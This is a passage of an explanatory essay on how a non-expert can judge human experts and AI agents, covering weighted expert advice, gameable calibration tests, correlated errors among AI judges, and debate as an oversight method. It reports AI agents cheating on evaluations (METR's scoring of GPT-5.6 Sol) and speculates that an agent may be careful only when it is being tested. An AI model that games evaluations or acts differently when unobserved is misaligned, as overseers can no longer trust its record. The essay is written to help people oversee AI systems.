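For 10 experts and 1,000 questions, this is √(1,000 × 2.303 / 2), or about 34. The best η is about 0.136, so each mistake reduces an expert's weight by roughly 13 per cent. If the best of the ten makes 50 mistakes, the supervisor should expect to make no more than 84, even though she knew nothing about any of them at the start.

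The proof tracks the experts' total weight, which starts at N. If the best expert makes L mistakes, his weight alone is e^−ηL at the end, so the total is at least that. But whenever the supervisor is likely to be wrong, much of the weight must be on experts who are wrong, and so the total shrinks. If she errs with probability q on some question, the total is multiplied by 1 − q + qe^−η, which is never more than e^(−ηq + η²/8). Let M be her expected number of mistakes over all T questions. The final total is then at most N × e^(−ηM + η²T/8). Putting the two limits together and taking logarithms gives

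M − L ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8,

and setting η to √(8 ln N / T) makes the right-hand side as small as possible, which is the bound above.

The bound grows slowly with the number of experts. With 1,000 experts it rises only from 34 to about 59, so including a few cranks does little harm. The bound is weaker for short series of questions. The possible excess is about 3 errors per 100 questions in a series of 1,000, 11 per 100 in a series of 100, and 34 per 100 in a series of ten, where the bound is too weak to be much use.

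Herrmann (2022), in *Prediction with expert advice applied to the problem of prediction with expert advice*, offers this method to Goldman's novice. Instead of choosing between her two experts, she can average their predictions, weighted by how well each has done. With two experts and 100 questions, the bound is about 6 mistakes. Herrmann admits that this partly answers Goldman's question by changing it. The method also works only when the questions come in a series and the novice can see the outcomes. The museum director has one bronze and one floor, and she won't see the outcome if she obeys an engineer who condemns the floor. Some versions allow for hidden outcomes, but Herrmann notes that their guarantees are weaker.

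Herrmann has public policy mainly in mind. A coastal city that divides its disaster budget between hurricanes and heatstroke can score its forecasters fairly, because the budget does not affect the weather. A city that wants to control house prices has a harder task, because its policy changes the prices the experts are trying to predict. Herrmann also hopes the method could calm the dispute about climate change. Each side expects its own experts to predict storms and temperatures better, so each should welcome a procedure that gives influence to the better predictors. This would help with Levy's worry about novices who cannot judge a live dispute, but only if both sides accept the measurements, and some of Levy's sceptics do not.

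Dishonest experts can exploit the method too. Herrmann describes work by Truong and colleagues on an expert who wants the supervisor to do badly. In one restricted setting, his best strategy is to answer honestly until he has enough weight and then lie. That result assumes he knows the outcomes in advance, and Herrmann points out that every lie reduces his influence, but one lie may be enough to do serious damage. The bound requires losses between 0 and 1, so if the director counts a collapsed floor as 1, an excess of 34 means as much damage as 34 collapsed floors.

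The supervisor herself can misuse the method by choosing which subjects to score together. Herrmann imagines a politician whose favoured experts are good on military matters and cyber security but bad on the environment. The politician combines all three into a single series called "security", and the experts' record on the first two gives them enough weight to sway environmental policy. A museum could make the same mistake without meaning to if it gave an engineer one score for steel and timber together.

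### When experts follow each other's records

Herrmann's novice listens to the experts without influencing them, but experts also listen to one another. Huang built a computer simulation to see what happens when they choose whom to believe by track record. Her simulated scientists try to work out how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and updates their opinion, some more accurately than others. They then move part of the way towards the average opinion of the colleagues with the best records. Whom they consult ranges from only the top 5 per cent of the community, for the most demanding scientists, to the top half, for the most open-minded. Everyone can see the records, which are complete and correct.

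Huang ran the simulation 600 times, for 100 rounds each, and compared the results with a version in which the scientists ranked one another but formed their opinions alone. Listening to the colleagues with the best records made the community less accurate on average. It also greatly weakened the link between how much other scientists relied on someone and how accurate that person was.

Huang's explanation is that early records mostly reflect luck. A few scientists predict the first tosses well, everyone consults them, and their errors spread. Later records ought to correct this, but by then the scientists' opinions are too similar for their records to show whose are more accurate. If the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, predictions will hardly distinguish someone who puts the chance at 70 per cent from someone who puts it at 72. Accuracy improved greatly when Huang made the scientists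 wait until round 51 before consulting anyone. It improved only modestly when half of them chose their informants at random, because they often listened to people who were wrong.

The simulation is very simple, and who is best matters less when everyone holds nearly the same opinion, as Huang acknowledges. She also discusses a similar model by Bruner and Holman in which communities do learn to rely on their most reliable members. In that model, scientists change whom they consult only gradually, so early luck has less time to determine whom they rely on. Her result therefore depends on how fast reputations form, but it still gives a supervisor reason to ask when an expert became prominent. If colleagues began to follow him after a few early successes, their later agreement with him adds little evidence of his competence beyond those successes.

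### Passing a test without knowing anything

Experts often give probabilities, which are hard to judge one at a time. If an engineer gives a floor a 90 per cent chance of holding and it collapses, his estimate may still have been right. The usual remedy is to check calibration, which means checking over many forecasts whether events happen as often as the expert's probabilities imply. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) shows that this can reveal little about how useful the forecasts are. Suppose dry and wet days alternate. A forecaster who gives a 50 per cent chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who predicts every day correctly with certainty. A third, who gives 10 per cent on dry days and 90 per cent on wet ones, is badly calibrated, but he is more useful than the first to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

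Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can become well calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does, if he chooses his forecasts at random by a suitable rule based on past forecasts and outcomes. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed that other tests have the same problem. If a test ends after a fixed number of days and gives any forecaster who announces the true probabilities at least, say, a 95 per cent chance of passing, then an ignorant forecaster who knows the test can also have at least a 95 per cent chance of passing, whatever the weather does.

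*Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) gives a simple example. A tester has a benchmark forecast that gives some probability to each of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten wet or dry days. A forecaster passes if he gave the sequence that actually occurs a higher probability than the benchmark did. An ignorant forecaster starts with the benchmark, picks one sequence at random, declares it impossible, and spreads its probability over all the others. He fails only if the sequence he ruled out occurs, and the chance of that is 1 in 1,024 whatever the weather does.

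Sandroni's general proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster, who wins if he passes, and Nature, which chooses the weather. If Nature has to announce its strategy in advance, the forecaster has a good reply to whatever it announces. Nature's strategy is always a set of probabilities for the weather, because even a random choice among several sets amounts to another set. The forecaster can announce that set, and the test must then pass him 95 per cent of the time because he is telling the truth. The minimax theorem says that in games of this kind a player who can guarantee a result by moving second can also guarantee it by moving first, if he is allowed to randomise. The forecaster therefore has a single random strategy that passes 95 per cent of the time against every kind of weather, and he needs no knowledge of the weather to use it.

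Foster and Vohra say that keeping the test secret doesn't solve the problem, because the forecaster can prepare for a mixture of all the tests he might face. But in practice he may be unable to find the winning strategy. They describe a quick test by Fortnow and Vohra that an ignorant forecaster could pass only if he could factor large numbers efficiently, which most computer scientists think is impossible on ordinary computers. A supervisor is unlikely to meet anyone who cheats by solving Sandroni's game, and cruder versions of Pomatto's trick are a more realistic danger. Foster and Vohra mention money managers who use derivatives to produce good returns for long periods while hiding the risk of a rare, very large loss. An engineer who approves every floor takes much the same risk, perhaps without realising it.

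The supervisor can avoid the theorem's result if she already knows something about the domain. Pomatto studies tests that reject any forecast inconsistent with an accepted theory of how the data arise. If the theory rules out enough possibilities, the tester can compare the forecaster with an imaginary observer who knows only the theory, and an ignorant forecaster can no longer be sure of passing. But a novice would have to get the theory from experts, so this remedy suits a scientific body better than a museum.

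Comparing rivals requires less knowledge. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, prove that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a simple test based on reputation can identify that forecaster to any desired precision within a fixed time. Suppose the true chance of rain is 90 per cent on some days and 10 per cent on others, equally often and in no pattern. The informed forecaster announces the right figure each day, and the ignorant one always says 50 per cent. Both are calibrated, but the informed forecaster gives much higher probabilities to what happens. The odds in his favour reach 20 to 1 after about eight days on average, as they did for the 90 per cent worker and the coin-flipper. The lottery argument fails here because the informed forecaster knows which probability was drawn for that day, while the ignorant one can announce only the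 average.

Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, use a different comparison, called cross-calibration. They check each forecaster's calibration separately for each combination of forecasts. If it rains on nine in ten of the days when one forecaster gives a 50 per cent chance of rain and the other gives 90, the check shows that the first forecaster is wrong on those days.

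Al-Najjar and Weinstein's result requires a real expert among the candidates. Foster and Vohra report a theorem by Olszewski and Sandroni that if a comparative test reliably selects a forecaster who knows the truth, then forecasters can all pass it when none of them knows the truth, even without coordinating. Feinberg and Stewart describe a test similar to cross-calibration that false experts cannot all manipulate at once, even when no true expert is present, though presumably it must sometimes fail a true one. The director can still use a simple comparison to see which of two engineers has done better, but she needs some other reason to think that either is good enough.

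### The record of an AI agent

An AI agent is much faster to test than an engineer because it can assess 1,000 floors in the time he takes to assess one. This makes the sample sizes that were out of the director's reach practical, as long as she has floors whose strength is already known. The difficulties are in interpreting the results.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, summarises an agent's results as a time horizon. It records how long skilled people take over each task in a collection, then estimates the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. It also reports a horizon for 80 per cent success, which is shorter because agents fail more often at long tasks. The gap can be wide. If an agent's odds of success fell in proportion to task length, an eight-hour horizon at 50 per cent would mean a two-hour horizon at 80 per cent and a five-minute horizon at 99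 per cent. Real agents may not follow this rule, but a supervisor who assigns an agent a day's work because its 50 per cent horizon is eight hours should expect it to fail about half the time.

The estimate also depends on what counts as success. In June 2026, METR's estimate of the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model had cheated. The higher figure means little, because METR had said in May, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its current tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. But the range shows that an agent's record can mislead a supervisor who doesn't check how the agent got its results. More runs would not have narrowed the range, because it came from different ways of scoring them. Scoring them properly requires somebody to notice when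 the agent got the right result in the wrong way, and that may take an expert. Faulty tests also make a record unreliable, by accepting wrong work or rejecting sound work.

Correcting an agent's work can also hide its errors from a supervisor. Azevedo (2026) calls this "masking" in *Minimal Oversight*, a theoretical paper on delegating work to AI systems. In his worked example, an agent gets two thirds of its outputs right and a reviewer catches and corrects 70 per cent of its errors. The finished work is right 90 per cent of the time (0.667 + 0.333 × 0.7), which makes the agent look 35 per cent better than it is. A director who sees only the finished reports might well decide that the agent no longer needs a reviewer, and errors would then rise from one report in ten to one in three.

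The supervisor can't work out the agent's accuracy from the finished reports unless she knows how good the reviewer is. If he catches 80 per cent of errors instead of 70, a 90 per cent record means the agent is right only half the time. Azevedo proposes recording the agent's uncorrected results separately and basing its authority on those. His model makes the optimistic assumption that the reviewer never spoils correct work, but the remedy doesn't depend on it. The remedy applies equally to people. A junior engineer whose senior partner quietly fixes his calculations will have an excellent record, but it will get worse when he works alone.

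Even an accurate record of uncorrected work covers only the kind of work already done. Huang asks whether success with electric cars is evidence of future success with electric helicopters. It presumably is some evidence, but nobody knows how much, and the question is harder to answer for agents because their abilities are so uneven. Test tasks also tend to have clear instructions and answers that a program can check, while the director's drawings may be incomplete and forty years old. The test questions may also have been in an agent's training data, in which case its score partly measures memory.

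An agent may also behave differently when nobody is checking. The dishonest expert in Herrmann's discussion is honest while he is earning trust, so his record up to that point looks perfect. An agent's record can mislead in the same way without any plan to deceive. If its training rewarded good work only where a scoring program could detect it, the agent may have learned to be careful only in situations that resemble a test. A thousand test results would not reveal this, because the agent would be careful in every test.

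The director can reduce this risk by drawing her sample from ordinary work. She lets the agent finish a large batch of reports, picks 60 at random, and pays an engineer to check them before anyone else corrects them. If all 60 are right, she can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 5 per cent of the batch are wrong. She has to draw a new sample whenever the developer replaces the model.

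## Using credentials and agreement among experts

The engineer who checks the director's sample of 60 reports has to be competent too. The director probably chose him because he holds a licence or because other engineers speak well of him. In both cases she is relying on other engineers' judgement, so she needs to know what they were judging and, when several agree, how many formed their opinions independently.

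### What a credential shows

Goldman treats degrees and licences as a form of agreement among experts. Examiners pass a candidate when they are satisfied that he has mastered the methods they consider fundamental and knows what they take to be the basic facts. The engineer's licence is therefore evidence that earlier engineers, when they examined him, thought he had learned what they knew, so it is only as reliable as their own knowledge. A college of astrologers could set hard examinations and fail its weaker students, but its diplomas would not be evidence that anyone could predict the future. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes's 1994 critique of the mental health profession, which cast doubt on the expertise behind its many credentials.

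If the director asks who certified the examiners, the answer will be another credential from older examiners. To end this regress, she needs something she can check herself, such as the fact that buildings designed by licensed engineers nearly always stay up. That is good evidence about the profession as a whole, but it doesn't help her choose between two licensed engineers. She also can't get this kind of evidence about a profession whose mistakes stay hidden.

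American courts have faced the same difficulty. From 1923, a judge deciding whether to admit scientific testimony had to ask whether its underlying principle had gained "general acceptance" in its field. In 1993 the Supreme Court made this one of four criteria, alongside peer review and publication. A judge who knows no chemistry can find out what chemists accept, but the practitioners of a bad method may well accept it too. Goldman adds that a field competing for funds may exaggerate the strength of its evidence, and that outsiders will find this hard to detect.

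Passing a licensing examination is weaker evidence of competence for an AI model than for a person, because a model's abilities are more uneven and the examiners assumed that candidates would have the simpler ones.

### How much a second opinion adds

Suppose one engineer, X, says that the floor will hold, and a second, Y, agrees. Let H be the claim that it will hold, and let X and Y in the formula stand for each man's saying so. By Bayes' theorem, the two opinions together multiply the director's odds on H by

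[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)].

The second fraction, which represents what Y adds, compares the probability that he agrees with X when X is right to the probability that he agrees when X is wrong. If Y repeats whatever X says, both probabilities are 1 and his agreement adds nothing. It also adds nothing if he agrees with X 80 per cent of the time, or 40, regardless of whether X is right. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

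Two opinions are conditionally independent when only the truth of the matter links them. If three engineers each judge 80 per cent of floors correctly, whether the floors are sound or weak, one engineer's approval multiplies the odds that a floor is sound by 0.8/0.2, or 4. Three conditionally independent approvals multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, so a director who started at even odds should be more than 98 per cent confident that the floor is sound. If the second and third engineers only repeat the first, she should be 80 per cent confident.

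Most colleagues fall somewhere in between. Suppose that half the time the second engineer copies the first, and the other half he does his own calculation, but the director can't tell which he has done. He will agree with a correct approval 90 per cent of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) and with a mistaken one 60 per cent of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), so his agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.5. His disagreement would divide them by 4, because he disagrees only when he has done the calculation. One dissenter in a close-knit profession can therefore be more informative than several colleagues who agree.

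So the larger group of experts does not necessarily have the better case. Ten engineers who all repeat one colleague provide evidence of only 4 to 1, while two who worked separately provide evidence of 16 to 1. Goldman thinks that outnumbering evolutionary scientists would not make creationists more credible than them, because he believes creationists depend more heavily on their leaders.

Y's opinion adds something only if he had a chance of noticing X's mistake. Goldman describes two ways he could have had one. Y may have reached his conclusion separately, for instance by running his own experiment, or he may have gone through X's reasoning, looked for objections X had missed, and found that none held. The director can get a separate conclusion by giving the second engineer the drawings without the first engineer's verdict. Even then, both engineers may take the timber's strength from the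 same outdated table, and an error in the drawings will mislead them both.

Experts may also agree because they share a sponsor. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those with drug-company sponsors. Company-funded studies that agree may therefore share a bias, though companies may also have chosen to study their more promising drugs.

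### Followers and cascades

Goldman's argument relies on the principle that opinions which are not independent add nothing. Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that this principle is not always true and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. He gives a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts.

A follower can add evidence if he is good at choosing whom to follow. Suppose the director thinks an engineer is equally likely to be good, and right 90 per cent of the time, or to be guessing, and right half the time. The engineer's approval then multiplies her odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. A builder who knows no engineering, but has worked with many engineers, adopts the opinions of four in five of the good ones and one in five of the guessers. If he adopts this engineer's opinion, the factor rises to 0.82/0.18, or about 4.6.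 Goldman's formula gives the same result, because such a builder is more likely to agree with the engineer when the engineer is right. The looser claim that people who copy add nothing is therefore false.

Followers add much less evidence when they follow each other. Coady draws here on economists' work on information cascades. Suppose engineers announce their verdicts in turn, after hearing the earlier ones, and each engineer's own calculation is right 80 per cent of the time. When the evidence is evenly balanced, an engineer goes by his own calculation. If the first two approve the floor, a third who calculates that it will fail should still approve it, because two calculations outweigh one. The same goes for everyone after him. Fifty approvals in a row are therefore 16-to-1 evidence that the floor will hold, the same as the first two alone.

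The director would struggle to tell a cascade from fifty separate discoveries because, as Levy argued about groupthink, judging independence takes knowledge of the field. Goldman partly concedes this, saying that a novice's grounds for judging independence may be very weak. Because experts in one field so often share teachers and influences, he also rejects the philosopher John Pollock's suggestion that people should presume independence when they have no reason to doubt it.

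Mayo-Wilson (2013), in *Reliability of Testimonial Norms in Scientific Communities*, reached a related conclusion with a mathematical model in which scientists share data within their speciality but only conclusions with outsiders. He compared simple rules, such as believing whatever most experts seem to believe, and found that their reliability depended strongly on how often messages went wrong and how much scientists talked to people outside their field. An outsider will rarely know either of these things. Levy's point is weaker when the supervisor commissions the opinions herself, because she can keep the experts from conferring.

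### Panels of AI models

A supervisor can consult several AI models cheaply and easily stop them from seeing one another's answers. But the models make many of the same mistakes, so their opinions are less independent than she might expect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the average was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. Among 349 models answering 12,032 questions, it was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A Google model and one from the firm Writer chose the same wrong answer on more than 99 per cent of the questions they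 both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. Mistakes in the answer keys may explain part of the overlap, since two models that correctly answer a wrongly marked question will appear to share an error.

Shared errors also distort the marks that models give one another. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions without an answer key. Their measure of similarity was how much more often two models agreed than independent models of the same accuracy would. The correction for accuracy is necessary because two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will agree on at least 81 per cent of questions. The judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues allowed for accuracy.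 One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked a small model from its own family right on 71 per cent of questions and a Llama model from Meta right on 67 per cent. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones, because a judge marks a correct answer as wrong whenever it gets the question wrong itself. A supervisor who uses an AI judge to choose between agents may therefore reject an agent because it is more capable than the judge.

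The effect on a panel can be expressed as a number of votes. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, then the average of their votes is as variable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies decide, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. He took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. However many such judges the panel had, it could never be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

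The panel's majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time. Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same individual records would have reached about 94 per cent. The panel's unanimous verdicts were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with more than 99.9 per cent for independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors slightly more alike. Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but the panel also had about two effective votes on a second test with clear right answers. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be worth between four and six votes on such ambiguous sentences, if the annotators are interchangeable.

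The best single judge scored 71.8 per cent, almost as much as the whole panel, and in Kohli's other tests the best judge beat the panel. But a supervisor can't identify the best judge without an answer key. The nine judges averaged about 67.5 per cent, so polling them all would still beat picking one at random by four or five points on average. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and instructions to check product descriptions for online shops, the panel beat every single judge, although it was worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 between families, which suggests that adding another company's model would help more than adding another set of instructions. In Kohli's main test the difference was much smaller, with correlations of 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them.

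Newer results on specialised questions are no more encouraging. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but this is weak evidence of collective knowledge, because 15 people guessing separately would include a right answer 98.7 per cent of the time if each question had four options.

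A supervisor can measure how much the errors of the judges on her own panel overlap. In the procedure from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the judges first mark a small set of items that have trusted answers, and the supervisor calculates the panel's effective number of votes from the correlation between their errors. Kohli's estimates settled after about 200 items, but someone still has to supply the trusted answers.

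### AI judges trained on expert consensus

A supervisor could instead have experts teach an AI judge their standards and let it do the marking. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) tested this on AI-written answers about the news in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*. All the researchers belong to Forum AI, the company that developed the method. They interviewed senior specialists about how they assess such answers and turned the interviews into written standards. Two other experts then applied the standards separately, and a third settled their disagreements. The team adjusted an AI judge to match the resulting judgments, then tested it on new items.

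The table shows the results on the new items. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between the two experts, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. F1 measures how well the judge reproduced the settled expert labels. It accounts for both false alarms and omissions, and a perfect match scores 1.

| Task | Agreement between experts (alpha) | AI judge against consensus (F1) |
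|---|---|---|
| Sorting cited sources into six types | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Flagging state-controlled outlets | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Deciding whether an answer is neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |

The team also asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to devise their own marking schemes from a short description of the task. The judge that had learned from experts reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.79 with them on which sources were bad, compared with 0.03 for Claude Code and 0.30 for Codex. The comparison was uneven because the experts' definition of a bad source covered particular categories that nobody had described to the two coding agents. Even the expert-taught judge matched the experts only loosely when it ranked whole answers by the quality of their sources, with a correlation of 0.37.

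Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that expert consensus is not the same as truth, and that another panel of equally qualified experts might have set different targets. Their judge, like a newly licensed engineer, has satisfied its examiners that it applies their standards. It can apply those standards to far more answers than the examiners could read, but its agreement with them is not evidence that the standards are right.

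### What disagreement shows without an answer key

A supervisor with no trusted answers can still learn something from experts' disagreements. When two experts give different answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 30 per cent of questions, their error rates must add up to at least 30 per cent, so at least one of them is wrong on 15 per cent or more. The two error rates add up to d + 2b, where d is the share of questions on which they disagree and b is the share on which both are wrong. Agreement doesn't show how often they are wrong, because two experts who agree on everything could both be right every time or wrong every time.

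With three experts whose errors are independent, she can work out how often each one is wrong. If the first two have error rates e₁ and e₂ and disagree on a share d₁₂ of the questions, then

1 − 2d₁₂ = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂).

The three pairs of experts give three equations for the three error rates. If every pair disagrees on 32 per cent of questions, for example, each expert is wrong on 20 per cent, assuming they all do better than guessing. Dawid and Skene published a more general method in 1979.

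The calculation underestimates the error rates of experts who make the same mistakes. If three experts were each wrong on 20 per cent of questions, and their errors had a correlation of 0.39, as on Kohli's panel, each pair would disagree on only about 20 per cent of questions and the formula would estimate their error rates at 11 per cent. When Kohli tried Dawid and Skene's method on his panel, it did slightly worse than a simple majority vote.

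Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, does not assume independence. He counts how often each judge gives each answer, then considers every possible answer key. Suppose a judge sorts ten items into a's and b's and calls four of them a. If the key contains seven a's, the judge can have labeled at most four of those seven correctly. The supervisor sets a minimum standard, and an alarm goes off if no possible key would let every judge meet it on every label.

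In his example, two graders, GPT-4 and a panel of researchers, compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers and picked a winner or declared a tie for each. He reports that any standard above 46 per cent would set off the alarm, but his own counts seem to allow a higher one. The researchers preferred the first answer 5 times and the second 10 times, and declared 10 ties, while GPT-4's counts were 4, 18 and 3. If the true numbers were 6, 15 and 4, the researchers could have correctly identified 5, 10 and 4 of them, and GPT-4 could have correctly identified 4, 15 and 3. Both would then be right at least two thirds of the time on every label. The reasoning behind the alarm is still sound, but a supervisor should set its threshold higher.

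Such limits can also be far from the actual number. In Corrada-Emmanuel's list of the 25 verdicts, the two graders disagree 11 times, so they must have made at least 11 mistakes between them. They made 24 when measured against the votes of a separate group of human experts.

As Corrada-Emmanuel says, checking for logical consistency can never show that judges who agree are wrong, and it can't establish that the questions have right answers. The alarm also doesn't identify which judge is at fault. But it avoids the regress that began with credentials, because it needs no further expert to vouch for the judges. A supervisor can treat the alarm as proof that something is wrong when it goes off, but shouldn't be reassured when it doesn't.

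### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Sometimes no available expert knows the answer, but each can rule out some possibilities. Suppose the museum has an AI agent that diagnoses damp patches, and a patch has five possible causes. The plumber can tell whether a pipe is leaking, and the roofer can tell whether the roof is leaking. If either finds no leak, he can rule out that cause but can't name the actual one.

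*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI agent's accuracy from such answers. For each case, the supervisor asks a randomly chosen specialist whether the cause lies in his field. If he says no, he excludes one of the four wrong causes, each with equal probability. An agent that is wrong about the case therefore has a one in four chance of having named the excluded cause. If the agent names the excluded cause in 5 per cent of the cases where the specialist says no, its error rate in those cases is 4 × 5, or 20 per cent. With K options, the error rate is K − 1 times the share of those cases in which the agent picks the excluded one.

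The multiplication also magnifies chance variation. Under Yin and colleagues' formula, the supervisor needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many exclusions as full answers to get the same precision, where A is the agent's accuracy. For the damp patches, with five causes and 80 per cent accuracy, the ratio is 4.75. In a test on medical abstracts, a model's accuracy was estimated at 68.8 per cent from exclusions alone, close to the 70.4 per cent estimated from full answers. In a small test on Japanese financial reports with 16 possible industries, the estimate from exclusions was 11 per cent with a standard deviation of about 16 points, which is nearly useless. Yin and colleagues recommend combining exclusions with any available full answers, including cases where a specialist says yes.

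The specialists' replies came from existing answer keys, so the tests do not show how well real specialists would do. If each specialist failed to recognise one in ten of the problems in his own field, he would sometimes rule out the true cause, and an agent that was always right would appear to be wrong about 10 per cent of the time.

A supervisor with only one agent to test has a simpler option if she trusts the specialists to recognise problems in their own fields. She can ask the specialist responsible for the cause the agent named whether the agent was right. Random questioning is more useful when she wants to reuse the replies, for example to test several agents on the same damp patches or to retest the agent after its developer replaces the model.

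## Questioning experts and letting them argue against each other

The director can also ask experts for their reasons and let them answer each other. Suppose a second engineer thinks the bronze will bring the floor down, and the director has both engineers discuss it for an hour. She won't be able to follow most of what they say, but she can see whether each has an answer to the other's objections.

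### What an argument shows to someone who can't follow it

Goldman distinguishes two ways an expert's argument can give a novice reason to believe its conclusion. In the first, which he calls direct justification, the novice sees that the premises are true and support the conclusion. Novices can rarely do this when experts disagree, because the experts are usually arguing about premises that only specialists can assess, and about how strongly those premises support the conclusion.

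Indirect justification comes from how the experts perform. Suppose the first engineer answers every objection the second one raises, while the second leaves several objections unanswered. The director can't tell whether the answers are correct, but a good explanation of the pattern is that the first engineer knows more and is therefore more likely to be right. Goldman calls this pattern "dialectical superiority" and says he means something more than skill in debating. He considers quick, smooth replies a much weaker sign, because they may mean that the engineer thought about the objection long ago, or only that the engineer is well practiced at replying.

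An answer is stronger evidence that the engineer is right if mistaken experts can seldom produce one. If experts who are right answer 90 per cent of objections and experts who are wrong answer 45 per cent, each answer doubles the odds that the engineer is right, and three unrelated answers multiply the odds by eight. If mistaken experts can always find something to say, an answer is no evidence. This is a problem for the director, because she has to count anything that sounds like an answer.

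Scott Brewer, whose 1998 paper Goldman cites, calls the same evidence "demeanour". He thinks it is an especially poor guide when people will pay well for it, as they did in the days of sophists like Gorgias and still do in adversarial courts. A lawyer choosing an expert witness can pass over anyone who hesitates, although a careful expert may hesitate because the question is hard.

### Expert witnesses in court

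American courts use two safeguards against bad experts. A judge first decides whether the jury may hear the testimony, and the other side can then cross-examine the witness and call its own expert. Since the Supreme Court decided *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* in 1993, federal judges have had to assess the expert's method for themselves. They use four criteria for scientific evidence, considering whether the method can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often it gives wrong results, and whether it is generally accepted.

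A judge can ask about tests and error rates without any scientific training, but has to understand the answers. *Asking the Gatekeepers* (Gatowski et al., 2001) surveyed 400 state judges. Most supported the role that *Daubert* gives to judges, but only 5 per cent clearly understood falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to refutation, and only 4 per cent clearly understood error rates. A judge who can't explain an error rate in an interview might still rule sensibly when a lawyer explains it, but the figures are discouraging because asking about error rates is part of a judge's job.

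The Supreme Court expected cross-examination and opposing evidence to deal with shaky testimony that judges let in. But Goldman notes that judges exclude testimony on the assumption that jurors are likely to be influenced by any expert they hear. If cross-examination reliably exposed bad experts, judges would have much less need to exclude them. Trials offer little evidence on whether it does, because usually nobody finds out the right answer afterwards. Researchers who study debate between AI systems can avoid this problem by choosing questions whose answers they already know.

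### Narrowing a dispute to one step

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems each state an answer, then take turns making short statements, and a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. One system's win is the other's loss, but both may give the same answer, so neither has to lie. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues say only experiments can settle.

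A small example shows how a debate can shorten an argument. Eight crates stand on a platform that can carry 400 kilograms. System A claims that their total weight is 380 kilograms, but system B has weighed them all and got 420. The director has time to weigh only one crate. She asks A for the weight of each half of the crates, asks B which of the two figures is wrong, and repeats this with the half B disputes.

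| What A has to split | A's figures (kg) | True figures (kg) | What B disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight crates, 380 | 200 + 180 | 200 + 220 | The last four |
| The last four, 180 | 105 + 75 | 105 + 115 | The last two |
| The last two, 75 | 50 + 25 | 50 + 65 | The eighth crate |

The director weighs the eighth crate, gets 65 kilograms where A said 25, and decides for B. A could have put the false weight elsewhere, but its figures for the two halves must add up to the total it has just claimed, so if the total is false, at least one of those figures is false too. If A had told the truth, any path B chose would have ended at a correct weight. The director needed three additions and one weighing. She would need ten rounds for 1,024 crates and about twenty for a million.

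Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers below a very large limit. The judge only has to add and subtract, then check whether a single number is prime at the end.

They also prove a general result, in which a computer program H replaces the human judge. H runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. If one debater makes a single statement x, the judge can settle questions of the form

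∃x H(q, x),

meaning "is there a statement x that makes H say yes?" These questions form the class NP, which contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check once somebody has found them. If an opponent may reply with y, the form becomes

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

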